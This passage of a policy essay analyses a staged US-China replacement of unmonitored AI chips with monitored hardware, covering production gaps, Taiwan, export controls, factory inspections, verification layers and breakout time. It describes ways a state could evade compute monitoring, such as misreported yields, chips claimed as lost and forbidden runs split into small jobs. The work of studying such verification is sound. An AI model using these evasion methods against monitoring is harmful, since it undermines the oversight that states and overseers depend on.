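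A working factory also takes months to fill new orders. Epoch AI assumes a five-month lag between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip that uses it. Operators replace chips every few years, so one factory can supply several generations. But a factory that a state starts building when it signs an agreement will probably supply no chips for the replacement.

### The gap in output

Epoch AI compares the 2026 output of Nvidia, whose chips TSMC makes, with that of Huawei, which relies increasingly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC:

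| | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2026 | 5.9 million | 1.5 million |
| Compute of those chips, in H100-equivalents | 23 million | 0.88 million |
| Best process for AI chips | TSMC's 3-nanometre class | SMIC's 7-nanometre class |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 224 million | 113 million |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4% as much compute. At the high end of Epoch AI's range, the figure would still be only 6%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give a lower estimate for China, putting its output at 1–2% of American AI chip production in 2026.

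China will lag in chip manufacturing for at least as long as any replacement is likely to take. American export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. Epoch AI expects this to hold the Chinese chipmaker SMIC at the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process or worse until at least the end of the decade. Tim Rühlig, an analyst at the European Union Institute for Security Studies quoted by DW, thinks China may need "a decade or so" to catch up.

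Analysts disagree about what limits Chinese production now. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) blames a shortage of capacity in SMIC's advanced plants. SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*), so it has little room to increase output. But SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would grow from 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 80,000 in 2027. It calculated that this capacity could yield tens of millions of Huawei processors a year if SMIC made nothing else with it.

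For Huawei, the tighter limit seems to be high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 use Chinese-made HBM. Half use a slower type of memory, and the rest depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile should run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, so if an agreement is signed in 2027, the gap might be wider than the table shows.

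### When the faster side finishes first

Suppose state A starts with 100 units of legacy compute and state B with 40. A's factories make 10 units of monitored compute a month and B's make 2. Each state replaces legacy compute with monitored compute, unit for unit, until it has no legacy chips left. After that, its factories' output adds to its total compute.

| Month | A, legacy + new | B, legacy + new | All chips, B ÷ A | Legacy chips |
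|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 + 0 | 40 + 0 | 0.40 | B has 40% as many as A |
| 5 | 50 + 50 | 30 + 10 | 0.40 | B has 60% as many as A |
| 10 | 0 + 100 | 20 + 20 | 0.40 | Only B has any |
| 15 | 0 + 150 | 10 + 30 | 0.27 | Only B has any |
| 20 | 0 + 200 | 0 + 40 | 0.20 | Neither has any |

Both sides have reason to object. If the new chips block forbidden work, A has no breakout capability after month 10, while B keeps some for another ten months. But A can also use those ten months to double its total compute, which halves B's compute relative to A's.

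If the agreement ends at month 20, the two sides are still far from equal, even though neither has any legacy chips. If both go back to making ordinary chips at the same rates, a year of production gives A 120 unmonitored units and B 24. The factories can switch back the next day if the monitoring is a separate device that workers attach at the end, but they need months if it is part of the processor.

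The real figures are more unequal. Nvidia produces enough compute in ten days to replace 5% of the American stock, while Huawei needs six weeks to do the same for China. At those rates, the United States could replace everything in about seven months and China in about 27. This comparison overstates the American advantage because it counts all of Nvidia's output, much of which goes to other countries, and leaves out Huawei's Chinese competitors. Even so, China's factories, rather than crews or inspectors, would probably limit the speed of replacement.

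### Keeping the two sides in step

The simplest remedy is for A to slow down. If it replaces 5 units a month while B replaces 2, both replace 5% of their original stock every month and finish together after 20 months. A's factories could make 200 units in that time, but A would need only 100. If it stored the rest, it would finish with 100 spare units, as many as it owned at the start, which would worry B. A would have to sell the surplus to countries that accept monitoring, or not make it.

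A could instead send chips to B. Together the two sides make 12 units a month and need 140, so they could both finish in just under 12 months if A supplied B with about 17 units. More than 40% of B's new chips would then come from its rival. B would worry about hidden flaws in them and about losing access to spare parts in a crisis.

| Remedy | Time to finish | Cost to the leader | Cost to the laggard |
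|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to the laggard's pace | 20 months | 100 units of output it can't install, and pressure to wait for every delay | Its rival keeps legacy chips for longer |
| Transfer chips | About 12 months | 17 units and some of its bargaining power | Dependence on chips its rival designed |
| Share production in a new plant | Several years before the first chips | Manufacturing secrets | Dependence on a plant it doesn't fully control |
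| Cap output at 5 units a month for A and 2 for B | 20 months | Half its production, and the income from it | No chance to catch up by building more factories |

A shared plant would come too late for the first replacement but might supply later ones. The states would disagree about where to put it, because the host could seize it. An output cap prevents the stockpile that slowing down alone would allow. The cap could continue after month 20 to keep the ratio at 0.40. With equal caps of 2 units a month, A would need more than four years to replace its chips.

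Transfers combined with a cap look best on these numbers, and the quantities are manageable. To finish in ten months, China would need about 1.2 million H100-equivalents beyond what Huawei can make, or about 6% of Nvidia's output over that time. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so those chips would cover about half the shortfall. However, they are legacy chips, so engineers would have to fit them with monitoring devices.

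The United States could sell China memory instead of whole chips. China would then design its own processors and have less reason to fear sabotage. But Epoch AI estimates that the stockpile of more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks was enough for only 1–2 million Huawei chips. At that rate, covering the shortfall would take roughly another 11 to 21 million stacks, and Nvidia is short of memory too.

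### The factories in Taiwan

The plants called "A's factories" are mostly in Taiwan, so the name is misleading. TSMC has around 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, according to the notes on the draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It, and probably only two or three plants support the process used to make most AI chips. China claims Taiwan and could blockade it.

Suppose 8 of A's 10 units a month come from Taiwan, and a blockade stops them halfway through A's replacement. A's remaining 50 units would then take 25 months instead of 5. A, the leader, would become the slower side, and if the rules required B to wait for A, China could delay the whole replacement by putting pressure on Taiwan. If the agreement had already broken down, a blockade would eliminate A's five-to-one advantage in production, giving China a reason to act against Taiwan at a dangerous time.

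The United States would therefore want more of its new chips to come from Arizona before it retired many old ones. That suggests waiting until at least late 2027, and longer for the most advanced processes. China might want to start sooner, while it still had that leverage. Taiwan's government could object to both timetables. It may see American dependence on its factories as a reason for the United States to defend it, so it would be unlikely to welcome a treaty that waited for replacement factories.

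An agreement would still need Taiwan's cooperation. Neither Washington nor Beijing recognises it as a state, so it could not easily sign alongside them. Inspectors from mainland China would be very unwelcome in its plants, but inspectors from other countries might be acceptable to both sides. TSMC would also lose sales under any cap on American chips, and would want compensation.

TSMC's factories have supplied both sides. McGuire says in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. A treaty that counted all of TSMC's output as American would not have counted any of these dies as China's.

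### Export controls as a one-sided ratio

The United States already influences the ratio between its compute and China's without an agreement. It began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which has over six times the processing power of the best chip it had previously approved. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) lists the conditions, which included checks to prevent military use, a 25% payment to the American government, and a cap on exports to China at half the number sold to American customers. That ratio would be generous by current standards, but it applied only to older chips.

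Chinese buyers received far fewer H200 chips than the limit allowed. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries in August. Each company could apparently buy up to 100,000, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. By November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to Reuters. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

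Under the new American rule on renting, issued in November, exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a datacenter providing significant compute to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is the processing power of about 760 H100s. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

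McGuire argues against selling H200 chips to China because three million of them in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. McGuire also argues that Huawei is falling further behind, so the United States need not sell chips to China to keep Huawei from becoming a serious competitor. Even if Huawei increased its chip production a hundredfold by 2027, it would have less than half of Nvidia's compute output.

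Brookings replied in February 2026 that strict controls make sense only if superintelligence is close, and that AI progress had reached a plateau. The release of Claude Mythos Preview about two months later undercut the plateau claim. The commercial argument, that controls cut American companies off from a huge market and leave it to Chinese suppliers, has held up better. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites industry observers who consider the shift to domestic chips irreversible whatever Washington does.

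Beijing's behaviour fits that claim and is a problem for both American arguments. McGuire thought China had probably refused an earlier, weaker chip to negotiate for a better one. China then got permission to buy the better chip but still held back most imports. Loosening the controls gave American companies less business than they had hoped for and China much less compute than critics had feared.

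The United States can impose export controls on its own, which is an advantage when using them to hold a ratio steady. But either government can change the ratio within weeks, as both did in 2026, and licences reveal little about how Chinese-made chips are used. Controls also encourage smuggling, which makes it harder to get an honest baseline count. They would be more useful if the United States offered to relax them in exchange for China retiring its legacy chips, much as it made arms deliveries to the Bosnian Federation depend on the Federation's compliance.

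### Why the MIRI draft is stricter about machines than chips

MIRI's draft treaty would presume approval for sales of AI chips within member states, but not for sales of the equipment to make them. The notes at If Anyone Builds It justify this difference on the grounds that a chip adds to a country's AI capacity for a few years, whereas a factory can keep producing chips for many years. The drafters especially worry that a country could join the treaty, use its membership to build up a chip industry, and then leave.

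Suppose state A sells state B 20 units of chips and B later leaves the agreement. B has 20 extra units until they wear out. If A instead sells B machines that raise its production from 2 units a month to 10, B gains 96 extra units in the first year after leaving and another 96 in the second.

China would object that this rule protects the American lead. It would have to accept monitoring while still depending on foreign chips, and its own factories would stay slow enough to hold up the replacement. In return, the draft would let members buy both chips and equipment, with closer scrutiny of equipment, while non-members could buy neither. This is a real incentive for a country with no chip industry, but a weaker one for China, which is already building its own equipment and has been turning away chips it could have bought.

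If monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved impossible, the drafters would consider banning all new AI chips. That would remove the race between factories, but the two sides could not replace legacy chips with new ones and would have to fit monitoring devices to the chips they already had.

### Watching the factory gates

The United States and the Soviet Union had a way to monitor a weapons factory without going inside. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25, whose first stage looked much the same from the outside. The Soviet Union assembled SS-25s at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, and the Americans wanted to be sure no SS-20s were leaving with them.

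Up to 30 American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk and watched the gates around the clock. They could patrol the perimeter, measure any vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned missile, X-ray shipments, and open as many as eight missile canisters a year. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made motors for the American Pershing missile.

The arrangement lasted 13 years under the INF Treaty, from 1988 to 2001, and American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under START I until December 2009. The X-ray machine was not ready until early 1990, and that March the Soviet side sent missiles out without letting the inspectors scan them. The two governments settled the dispute, and the inspectors stayed on after the Soviet Union dissolved.

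Chip factories would be much harder to monitor from the gate than missile plants. Missiles are so large that inspectors could ignore every small package, but a worker could carry AI processors out in a lunchbox. A missile plant ships a modest number of missiles a year, while SMIC's advanced lines process tens of thousands of wafers a month, many of them for phones. Inspectors under the INF Treaty were also looking for a banned product, whereas chip inspectors would have to count a permitted one. They would need to open samples of finished chips as well, because they could not tell from the gate whether the chips' monitoring features worked.

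Inspectors could count the wafers going into the factory, but this gives only a rough estimate of how many working chips come out. One standard wafer holds about 60 of the largest AI processors, and some always have defects. If a factory reports that 60% work when 70% do, it can hide six good processors from every wafer. At 10,000 wafers a month, that is 60,000 hidden processors a month.

Comparing records from several kinds of plant would help inspectors spot missing chips. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests watching memory production, processor fabrication, packaging, testing and server assembly, as well as the supply of lithography machines. An Nvidia Blackwell chip uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so 80,000 missing stacks could mean 10,000 missing chips. But half of Huawei's chips in 2026 don't use HBM, so a count of HBM stacks would miss them. Inspectors would also have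 to track the ordinary memory used in those chips, even though most memory of that kind goes into other products.

The companies would resist letting a rival's inspectors near their production lines, since their manufacturing processes are among their most valuable secrets. Inspecting the packaging plants, where processors and memory are joined, would expose less than inspecting the fabs. Inspectors would need to start well before the first batch of new chips, because those chips would come from wafers that had entered the factories about five months earlier. They would also have to stay for as long as the plants could make AI chips, which could easily be longer than the 13 years of inspections under the INF Treaty.

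## Verifying each stage

Inspectors at the factories can count new chips, but each state also needs to know where the chips go, what they do there and what has happened to the old ones. No system of checks would catch everything. *Verification for International AI Governance* quotes George Shultz, the American Secretary of State, who testified in 1988 that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" but that the INF Treaty's checks were good enough. In a staged replacement, the checks are good enough if the other side can discover cheating and respond before the cheater gains a decisive edge:

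detection time + response time < breakout time.

The other side might respond to cheating by restarting sealed legacy chips. The response time is how long that side needs to cancel out the cheater's advantage.

### Why the early stages are hardest to check

Suppose a forbidden project would give either side a decisive edge after 120 unit-months of work, which 40 units of compute could do in three months. Suppose also that the new chips block forbidden work, so the project has to run on legacy chips. A and B again start with 100 and 40 units:

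| Legacy chips replaced | A's legacy units | A's breakout time | B's legacy units | B's breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.2 months | 40 | 3 months |
| 50% | 50 | 2.4 months | 20 | 6 months |
| 75% | 25 | 4.8 months | 10 | 12 months |
| 90% | 10 | 12 months | 4 | 30 months |
| All, except 1 unit that each has hidden | 1 | 10 years | 1 | 10 years |

If detection takes three months and the response takes two, the checks work only against a state with fewer than 24 legacy units. A could therefore rely on them once B had replaced a little over 40% of its chips, but B would have to wait until A had replaced more than 76%. At the start, even instant detection would not protect B, because A could break out in less than the two months a response takes. B faces that danger without an agreement too, so the early steps need only avoid making it worse.

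The physical work also makes a half-finished replacement hard to check, because many datacenters would contain both monitored and legacy chips. Verifying what the monitored chips were doing would not show what the legacy chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that improvements in distributed training will let several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out a large training run together. Legacy chips spread across many buildings could therefore be used together for a dangerous training run.

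Slow connections would reduce this risk. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips keep fast links to each other but have a very slow link to the outside. They can still send text to customers, but they cannot exchange data fast enough to help train a large model elsewhere. This setup would probably need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. The setup would suit legacy chips that have not yet been replaced.

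Each step also requires transporting large numbers of old and new chips. If 1% of the old chips in each 5% batch went missing on the way to destruction, the United States would have about 128,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for after twenty batches, more than Horinger contains. Destroying or sealing the old chips in the building where they ran would avoid much of this problem.

The monitoring devices would also be new, and some would break. If one in a thousand failed each month, a batch of 100,000 monitored chips would produce 100 alarms a month. Inspectors would have to tell faults from tampering without knowing much about how often the devices normally fail. Running a small trial batch for several months would give them a failure rate to compare with.

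### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart would mainly count chips rather than datacenters, because few companies make the chips, while secret datacenters may be hard to detect. Choussat and Khoja suggest comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the compute at declared sites. Suppose the records show that a country received a million chips. If inspectors find 940,000 at declared sites and confirm that 30,000 were scrapped, the government has to explain the other 30,000. Satellite images and electricity use can help inspectors look for them.

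After the count, the chips have to stay where inspectors found them. Inspectors could immediately install cameras to monitor them. Later, servers in known places could check each chip's location by timing how quickly it answers their signals. Each chip would identify itself with a secret key, so this method would fail if someone could copy the key. Scher and Thiergart think the method probably needs chips with better security.

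Today's records are useful for discovering smuggling routes, but their large gaps make them poor for establishing a total. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used government, trade and company records to trace restricted Nvidia chips to China. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. It also found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth about $13.4 million, which would be fewer than 500 chips at that price. Epoch AI found evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations, less than half of its central estimate of 660,000.

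The AI Futures Project is far more optimistic, estimating that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about the plan, says about 99% of AI compute is in large datacenters that states could declare. The project also estimated, with 80% confidence, that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence of cheating. That estimate assumes the American government does its part competently.

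The number of missing chips depends heavily on whether the 1.5% is a share of China's chips or of the world's. Suppose China had 10 million of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents. Then 1.5% of its own stock would be 150,000, but 1.5% of the world's would be 3 million, or 30% of China's stock. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander applies the 98.5% to each country's own chips, while the team's range for diverted chips refers to the world total.

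Some of the optimism also comes from expected growth in the world's stock of compute. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, but they would be only 0.33% of a world stock of 200 million. They could still train the same models, so their smaller share does not by itself make them less dangerous.

### How long a hidden project would take

In one branch of its scenario, the AI Futures Project assumes that a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of those are used for AI research and development, so legitimate researchers have about 200 times as much compute as the covert project. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a commenter defending the plan's estimates says that the leading AI companies would have had about 30 times as much compute as the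 covert project before the agreement.

The team infers from such figures that a hidden project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive edge, because AI research depends on experiments and experiments depend on compute. If progress were exactly proportional to compute, four months of work at a leading company would take the covert project ten years. The project would also have trouble replacing its chips as they wore out. The same commenter estimates a chance of around 10% that such a project would match top human experts undetected before 2040. The estimated chance that the agreement would collapse or seriously weaken by then is about 50%.

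Better algorithms could greatly shorten the breakout time, because a covert project can read or steal ideas more easily than it can obtain chips. If the compute needed for a given capability fell fivefold a year, as the estimate from Meta's models suggests, the project would make up its thirtyfold disadvantage in about two years. If it fell twofold a year, this would take about five years. The project could then do what a leading company could have done at the start of the agreement, which might or might not give it a decisive edge over rivals that had also advanced.

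Plan A would therefore limit progress in algorithms while allowing compute to grow. In the discussion under *AI 2040*, one reader objected that researchers would probably still find an algorithm that needed only modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. The research by Gundlach and colleagues broadly supports that reply, but it covers past algorithms and cannot rule out a different kind of breakthrough.

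A member of the team warns that covert projects would be much more worrying if the agreement began when AI was already automating AI research. The scenario's agreement starts in 2029, but IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research and development by 2028. If they are right, a covert project might have AIs doing its research from the start, and ten years would be far too optimistic. A covert project would also progress faster if it could secretly use the advanced AI systems that the agreement permits, so Plan A includes monitoring how people use them.

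The ten-year figure applies only to a project that has to stay hidden. A state that openly took over its monitored datacenters would have far more compute. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* mentions a critic, Tom Davidson, who calls this the "dry tinder" problem because the plan would build up a huge stock of chips that somebody could redirect if the rules collapsed. The other side would detect the takeover immediately, so the outcome would depend on how fast it could respond.

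### Seeing what a chip is doing

A flexHEG's secure processor would sit beside the AI chip, possibly in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The processor can save snapshots of the AI chip's memory and control which other chips the AI chip exchanges data with. If an operator declares that a chip is answering customers' questions with an approved model, the processor can compare the chip's memory with that declaration and report only whether they match, so the other side never sees the model or the questions.

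In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Those two years have now passed. IFP wrote in 2026 that no technology for verifying the use of AI chips was mature, that most of the promising ones were not yet working prototypes, and that barely 50 people worldwide worked on them, even by optimistic measures. Shortages of staff and equipment explain part of the delay. A single rack of advanced AI hardware can cost over $3 million. The device is also hard to design, because it has to resist tampering by a government that may have it in its own building for years.

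### Six layers of checks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six "layers" that could each verify compliance largely independently of the others. They are concerned with activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, not with smaller experiments. The last column of the table combines their assessment with IFP's account of the field in 2026:

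| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Each side must trust chips that its rival may have designed | Basic versions on sale; versions secure against a hostile state unbuilt |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chip | Networking equipment exists; a complete system does not |
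| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total activity, and trusted chips repeat some of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems | Meters exist; a complete system does not |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Established method; no joint US-Chinese programme |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well | Established method; no joint US-Chinese programme |
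| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Hard for third parties to confirm | In use |

FlexHEGs belong mainly to the network-tap layer in this scheme. Confidential Computing, the feature already on sale, keeps data secret while a chip processes it and can prove to outsiders which software is running. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

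Several imperfect layers can catch violations much more reliably than one. If each of the three staff and intelligence layers had a 50% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 87.5% of the time. With all six layers at 50% each, the figure would be 98.4%. These figures assume that the layers fail independently, but network taps and analog sensors may both need trusted clusters to analyse their data, so one compromised cluster could disable both layers.

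A secret project is also more likely to be detected if it involves more people. If each member had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a team of 500 would have a 99% chance of exposure that year, and a team of 50 a 39% chance. A government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so the true figures could be far lower. If AI did more of the research, fewer people would have to keep the secret.

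The sensors support compute accounting, in which a datacenter declares all the work its chips have done and inspectors confirm enough of it to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. If inspectors can account for 97% of the work in a datacenter with 10,000 chips, the other 3% equals 300 chips running full time, which may be harmless. Across the whole American stock, however, 3% is about 380,000 H100-equivalents, not much less than Plan A's covert project. A state might therefore gain as much from small accounting errors at its declared sites as from a secret datacenter.

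### A datacenter that both sides trust

Inspectors may need to examine a model without either government letting the other see its secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a neutral datacenter that both sides would build, maintain and guard together. A check would work as follows:

1. As a state's chips work, the state produces a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from the model, its software and its data. The code reveals nothing about them, but the state cannot later substitute different files without the change showing.
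2. The state sends the real files to the neutral datacenter in encrypted form.
3. The other state sends its own tests, which it also keeps secret.
4. The datacenter confirms that the files match the commitment and runs the tests.
5. Both states receive the result, for instance that a training run stayed below the agreed limit, but neither sees the other's files.

The commitments could come from Confidential Computing, on chips that already have it, or from new network equipment that records all traffic in and out of a sealed group of machines. The two methods could run in parallel, so that a flaw in one would not ruin the check.

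The network equipment suits a staged replacement because it does not need the most advanced chips, so the two states could make its components together in an older factory that both could inspect. The report estimates that they might design, build and install it in as little as several months of focused work. New features inside AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's compute, and each side would suspect the other of hiding something in the design.

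Nobody has built a neutral datacenter of this kind. In 2026 IFP was still recommending a pilot datacenter whose work outsiders could fully verify. It cites a RAND estimate of $37–50 million for a small secure facility and $277–345 million for a larger one. Those figures cover protecting AI models from theft, not running joint inspections, but they suggest money would not be the main obstacle. The AI Futures Project similarly expects its initial verification hardware to cost less than $10 billion in total and to add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new datacenter.

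The location would be harder to agree on. If the neutral datacenter were in China, American companies would worry that China might seize it with their models inside, and Chinese companies would have the same worry about a site in the United States. Putting it in a third country would reduce this risk, but both rivals would have to trust that country's government to keep the other out.

### How many chips to test

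Inspectors also need to know that the chips and monitoring devices match the agreed design. *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that the techniques that might reveal a finished chip's full structure would destroy the chip, so inspectors would have to test a random sample.

Suppose a batch of a million chips includes 1,000 that somebody has altered, and inspectors test one chip in every 1,000. Each altered chip then has a 99.9% chance of escaping the test. The chance that all 1,000 escape is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of finding at least one is

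1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

The result depends on the number of altered chips and the share tested:

| Altered chips | 1 in 1,000 tested | 3 in 1,000 tested | 1 in 100 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 95% | More than 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 99% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

Spreading the altered chips over twenty batches would not help the cheater, because the total number would not change. At $30,000 each, destroying 1,000 chips would cost $30 million, or 0.1% of the price of a million chips. Inspectors could test even fewer if only large violations mattered. If a state needed 100,000 altered chips to gain anything useful, testing one chip in 10,000 would almost always find at least one of them.

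These figures assume that the test always recognises an altered chip. If it succeeds only half the time, the 63% falls to 39%. Inspectors also have to choose the sample themselves, after the owner has committed to a complete list of chips. Sampling does not help detect a flaw that the designer has hidden in every chip, because a test that misses it in one will miss it in all of them. The two states would have to look for such flaws by reviewing the design and comparing it with the finished chips, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

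The same calculation applies to computing jobs. If a state splits a forbidden training run into 1,000 declared jobs and the other side reruns one in every 1,000 jobs, the chance of checking at least one job from the forbidden run is again 63%. IFP suggests automating these spot checks so that nobody from the other side sees the sensitive data.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) argues that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms agreements. A state has to reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but revealing too much threatens its security. If proving compliance requires revealing more than is safe, the two sides cannot reach an agreement, even if both would prefer one to an arms race. Disclosure is risky because information collected to monitor an agreement can also reveal targets or other military capabilities, according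 to the Belfer Center's seminar notice *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*.

A complete count of datacenters would show each side where its rival kept its last legacy chips near the end of a replacement, when a surprise attack on them could be most decisive. Records of power use might reveal that a military datacenter had become unusually busy before an operation. Inspectors who read a company's logs could learn how to build its models.

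AI makes the problem worse because the same chips have both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that states do not want arms control to limit valuable civilian uses of a technology. An inspector who finds a missile has learned most of what matters, but one who finds an AI chip must still determine what it is being used for, which may be secret even when the use is permitted.

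Some precautions would reduce the exposure. Location signals could show only a chip's general location, and governments could keep AI datacenters away from sensitive military sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* also suggests studying datacenters in shipping containers. Both sides could inspect the containers before armed forces moved them to undisclosed places. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any use of the devices for enforcement.

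A state could also release sensitive records after a delay, when they no longer revealed current operations. But the delay adds to detection time. In the earlier example, detection and response take five months, so a six-month delay would raise the total to 11. That would be fast enough once a state had only 10 legacy units left, because its breakout time would be 12 months, but far too slow when it had 50. Armed forces could therefore have more secrecy late in the replacement than at the beginning, when they would probably be most reluctant to open their sites.

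### Inspectors now or new hardware first

Choussat and Khoja think human inspectors inside the AI companies could verify a slowdown today. Inspectors could begin with the jobs that used the most compute, question the people who ran them, and have AI systems search the companies' other records. They accept that a determined government might defeat monitoring hardware, but think it would have much more trouble deceiving inspectors who could see the machines, logs and staff. Scher and Thiergart agree that greater access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

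IFP wants to develop the technology first. It argues that a reliable international agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down datacenters. Better tools would let governments restrict only the most dangerous work. Without them, IFP warns, pacing AI development "could become a euphemism for pausing it". If governments needed an agreement before the tools were ready, IFP expects intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking.

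The two sides largely agree about what is technically possible but disagree about what governments would accept. Choussat and Khoja point out that Russian and American inspectors counted warheads inside each other's military bases for more than two decades. But those inspectors could count warheads without reading the designers' files. A full hardware replacement would also have to cover thousands of ordinary businesses as well as the armed forces, and neither government is likely to let a rival read their logs.

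Breakout time is a reason to start with inspectors. Legacy chips are most numerous at the beginning, when few monitored chips exist, so people and simple network recorders would have to do most of the checking. Monitoring hardware could take over as it was shown to work. If the two sides delayed the first step until all the hardware was ready, they would have no checks in the meantime, while their stocks of legacy chips kept growing.

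The two states would need to know how long the new devices take to expose a cheater before relying on them. IFP proposes a contest that could measure this. Each team would run a small AI cluster under a mock agreement and try to monitor the others. Prizes would go to teams that broke the rules without being caught and to teams that proved a rival had broken them.

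## If one side stops halfway

Catching a violation helps only if the other side knows how to respond, and the right response depends on why the replacement has stopped. A state may honestly want to finish its batch on time but be unable to. The two sides may disagree about whether a finished batch meets the rules. A government may announce that it is withdrawing. Or one side may discover that the other has been secretly breaking the rules.

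An honest failure to account for chips and deliberate cheating can look the same from outside. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project worries that smuggling could leave even the Chinese government unsure where its chips are. It might sincerely want an agreement and still be unable to prove it was complying. Aarne and Petrie describe the opposite case, in which a government sends chips to a secret datacenter and claims to have lost them. That excuse is believable only if some chips go missing anyway. If monitored chips needed regular permission to keep working, the two sides could refuse it to any chip that had disappeared, without first agreeing on who was to blame.

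### The same event at three stages

Suppose A starts with 100 units of compute and B with 40, and each replaces 10% of its chips per step. The new chips are as fast as the old ones but block forbidden work. The table gives the breakout capability of A and then B, at points when A has replaced 10%, 50% and 90% of its chips:

| Event | Early (10%) | Middle (50%) | Late (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, both on schedule | 90 and 36 | 50 and 20 | 10 and 4 |
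| B is one batch late and still runs its old chips | 90 and 40 | 50 and 24 | 10 and 8 |
| B doubts that A's latest batch blocks forbidden work | 90–100 and 36 | 50–60 and 20 | 10–20 and 4 |
| B withdraws openly and A follows at once | 90 and 36 | 50 and 20 | 10 and 4 |
| A discovers that B has 5 hidden units | 90 and 41 | 50 and 25 | 10 and 9 |
| A discovers that B has unlocked all its new chips | 90 and 40 | 50 and 40 | 10 and 40 |

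Most of these events matter more the later they happen. A delayed batch raises B's breakout capability from 40% of A's to 44% at the early stage, but to 80% at the late stage. A dispute over one batch hardly affects B's estimate of A's strength at first, but near the end it leaves B unable to tell whether A has 2.5 or 5 times B's breakout capability.

Open withdrawal is the exception, because the ratio stays at 0.40 and each side has less and less compute to break out with. A state that leaves at the late stage can use only a tenth of its original compute for forbidden work until its factories make more unrestricted chips. This holds only if the new chips block forbidden work and the other side leaves just as quickly.

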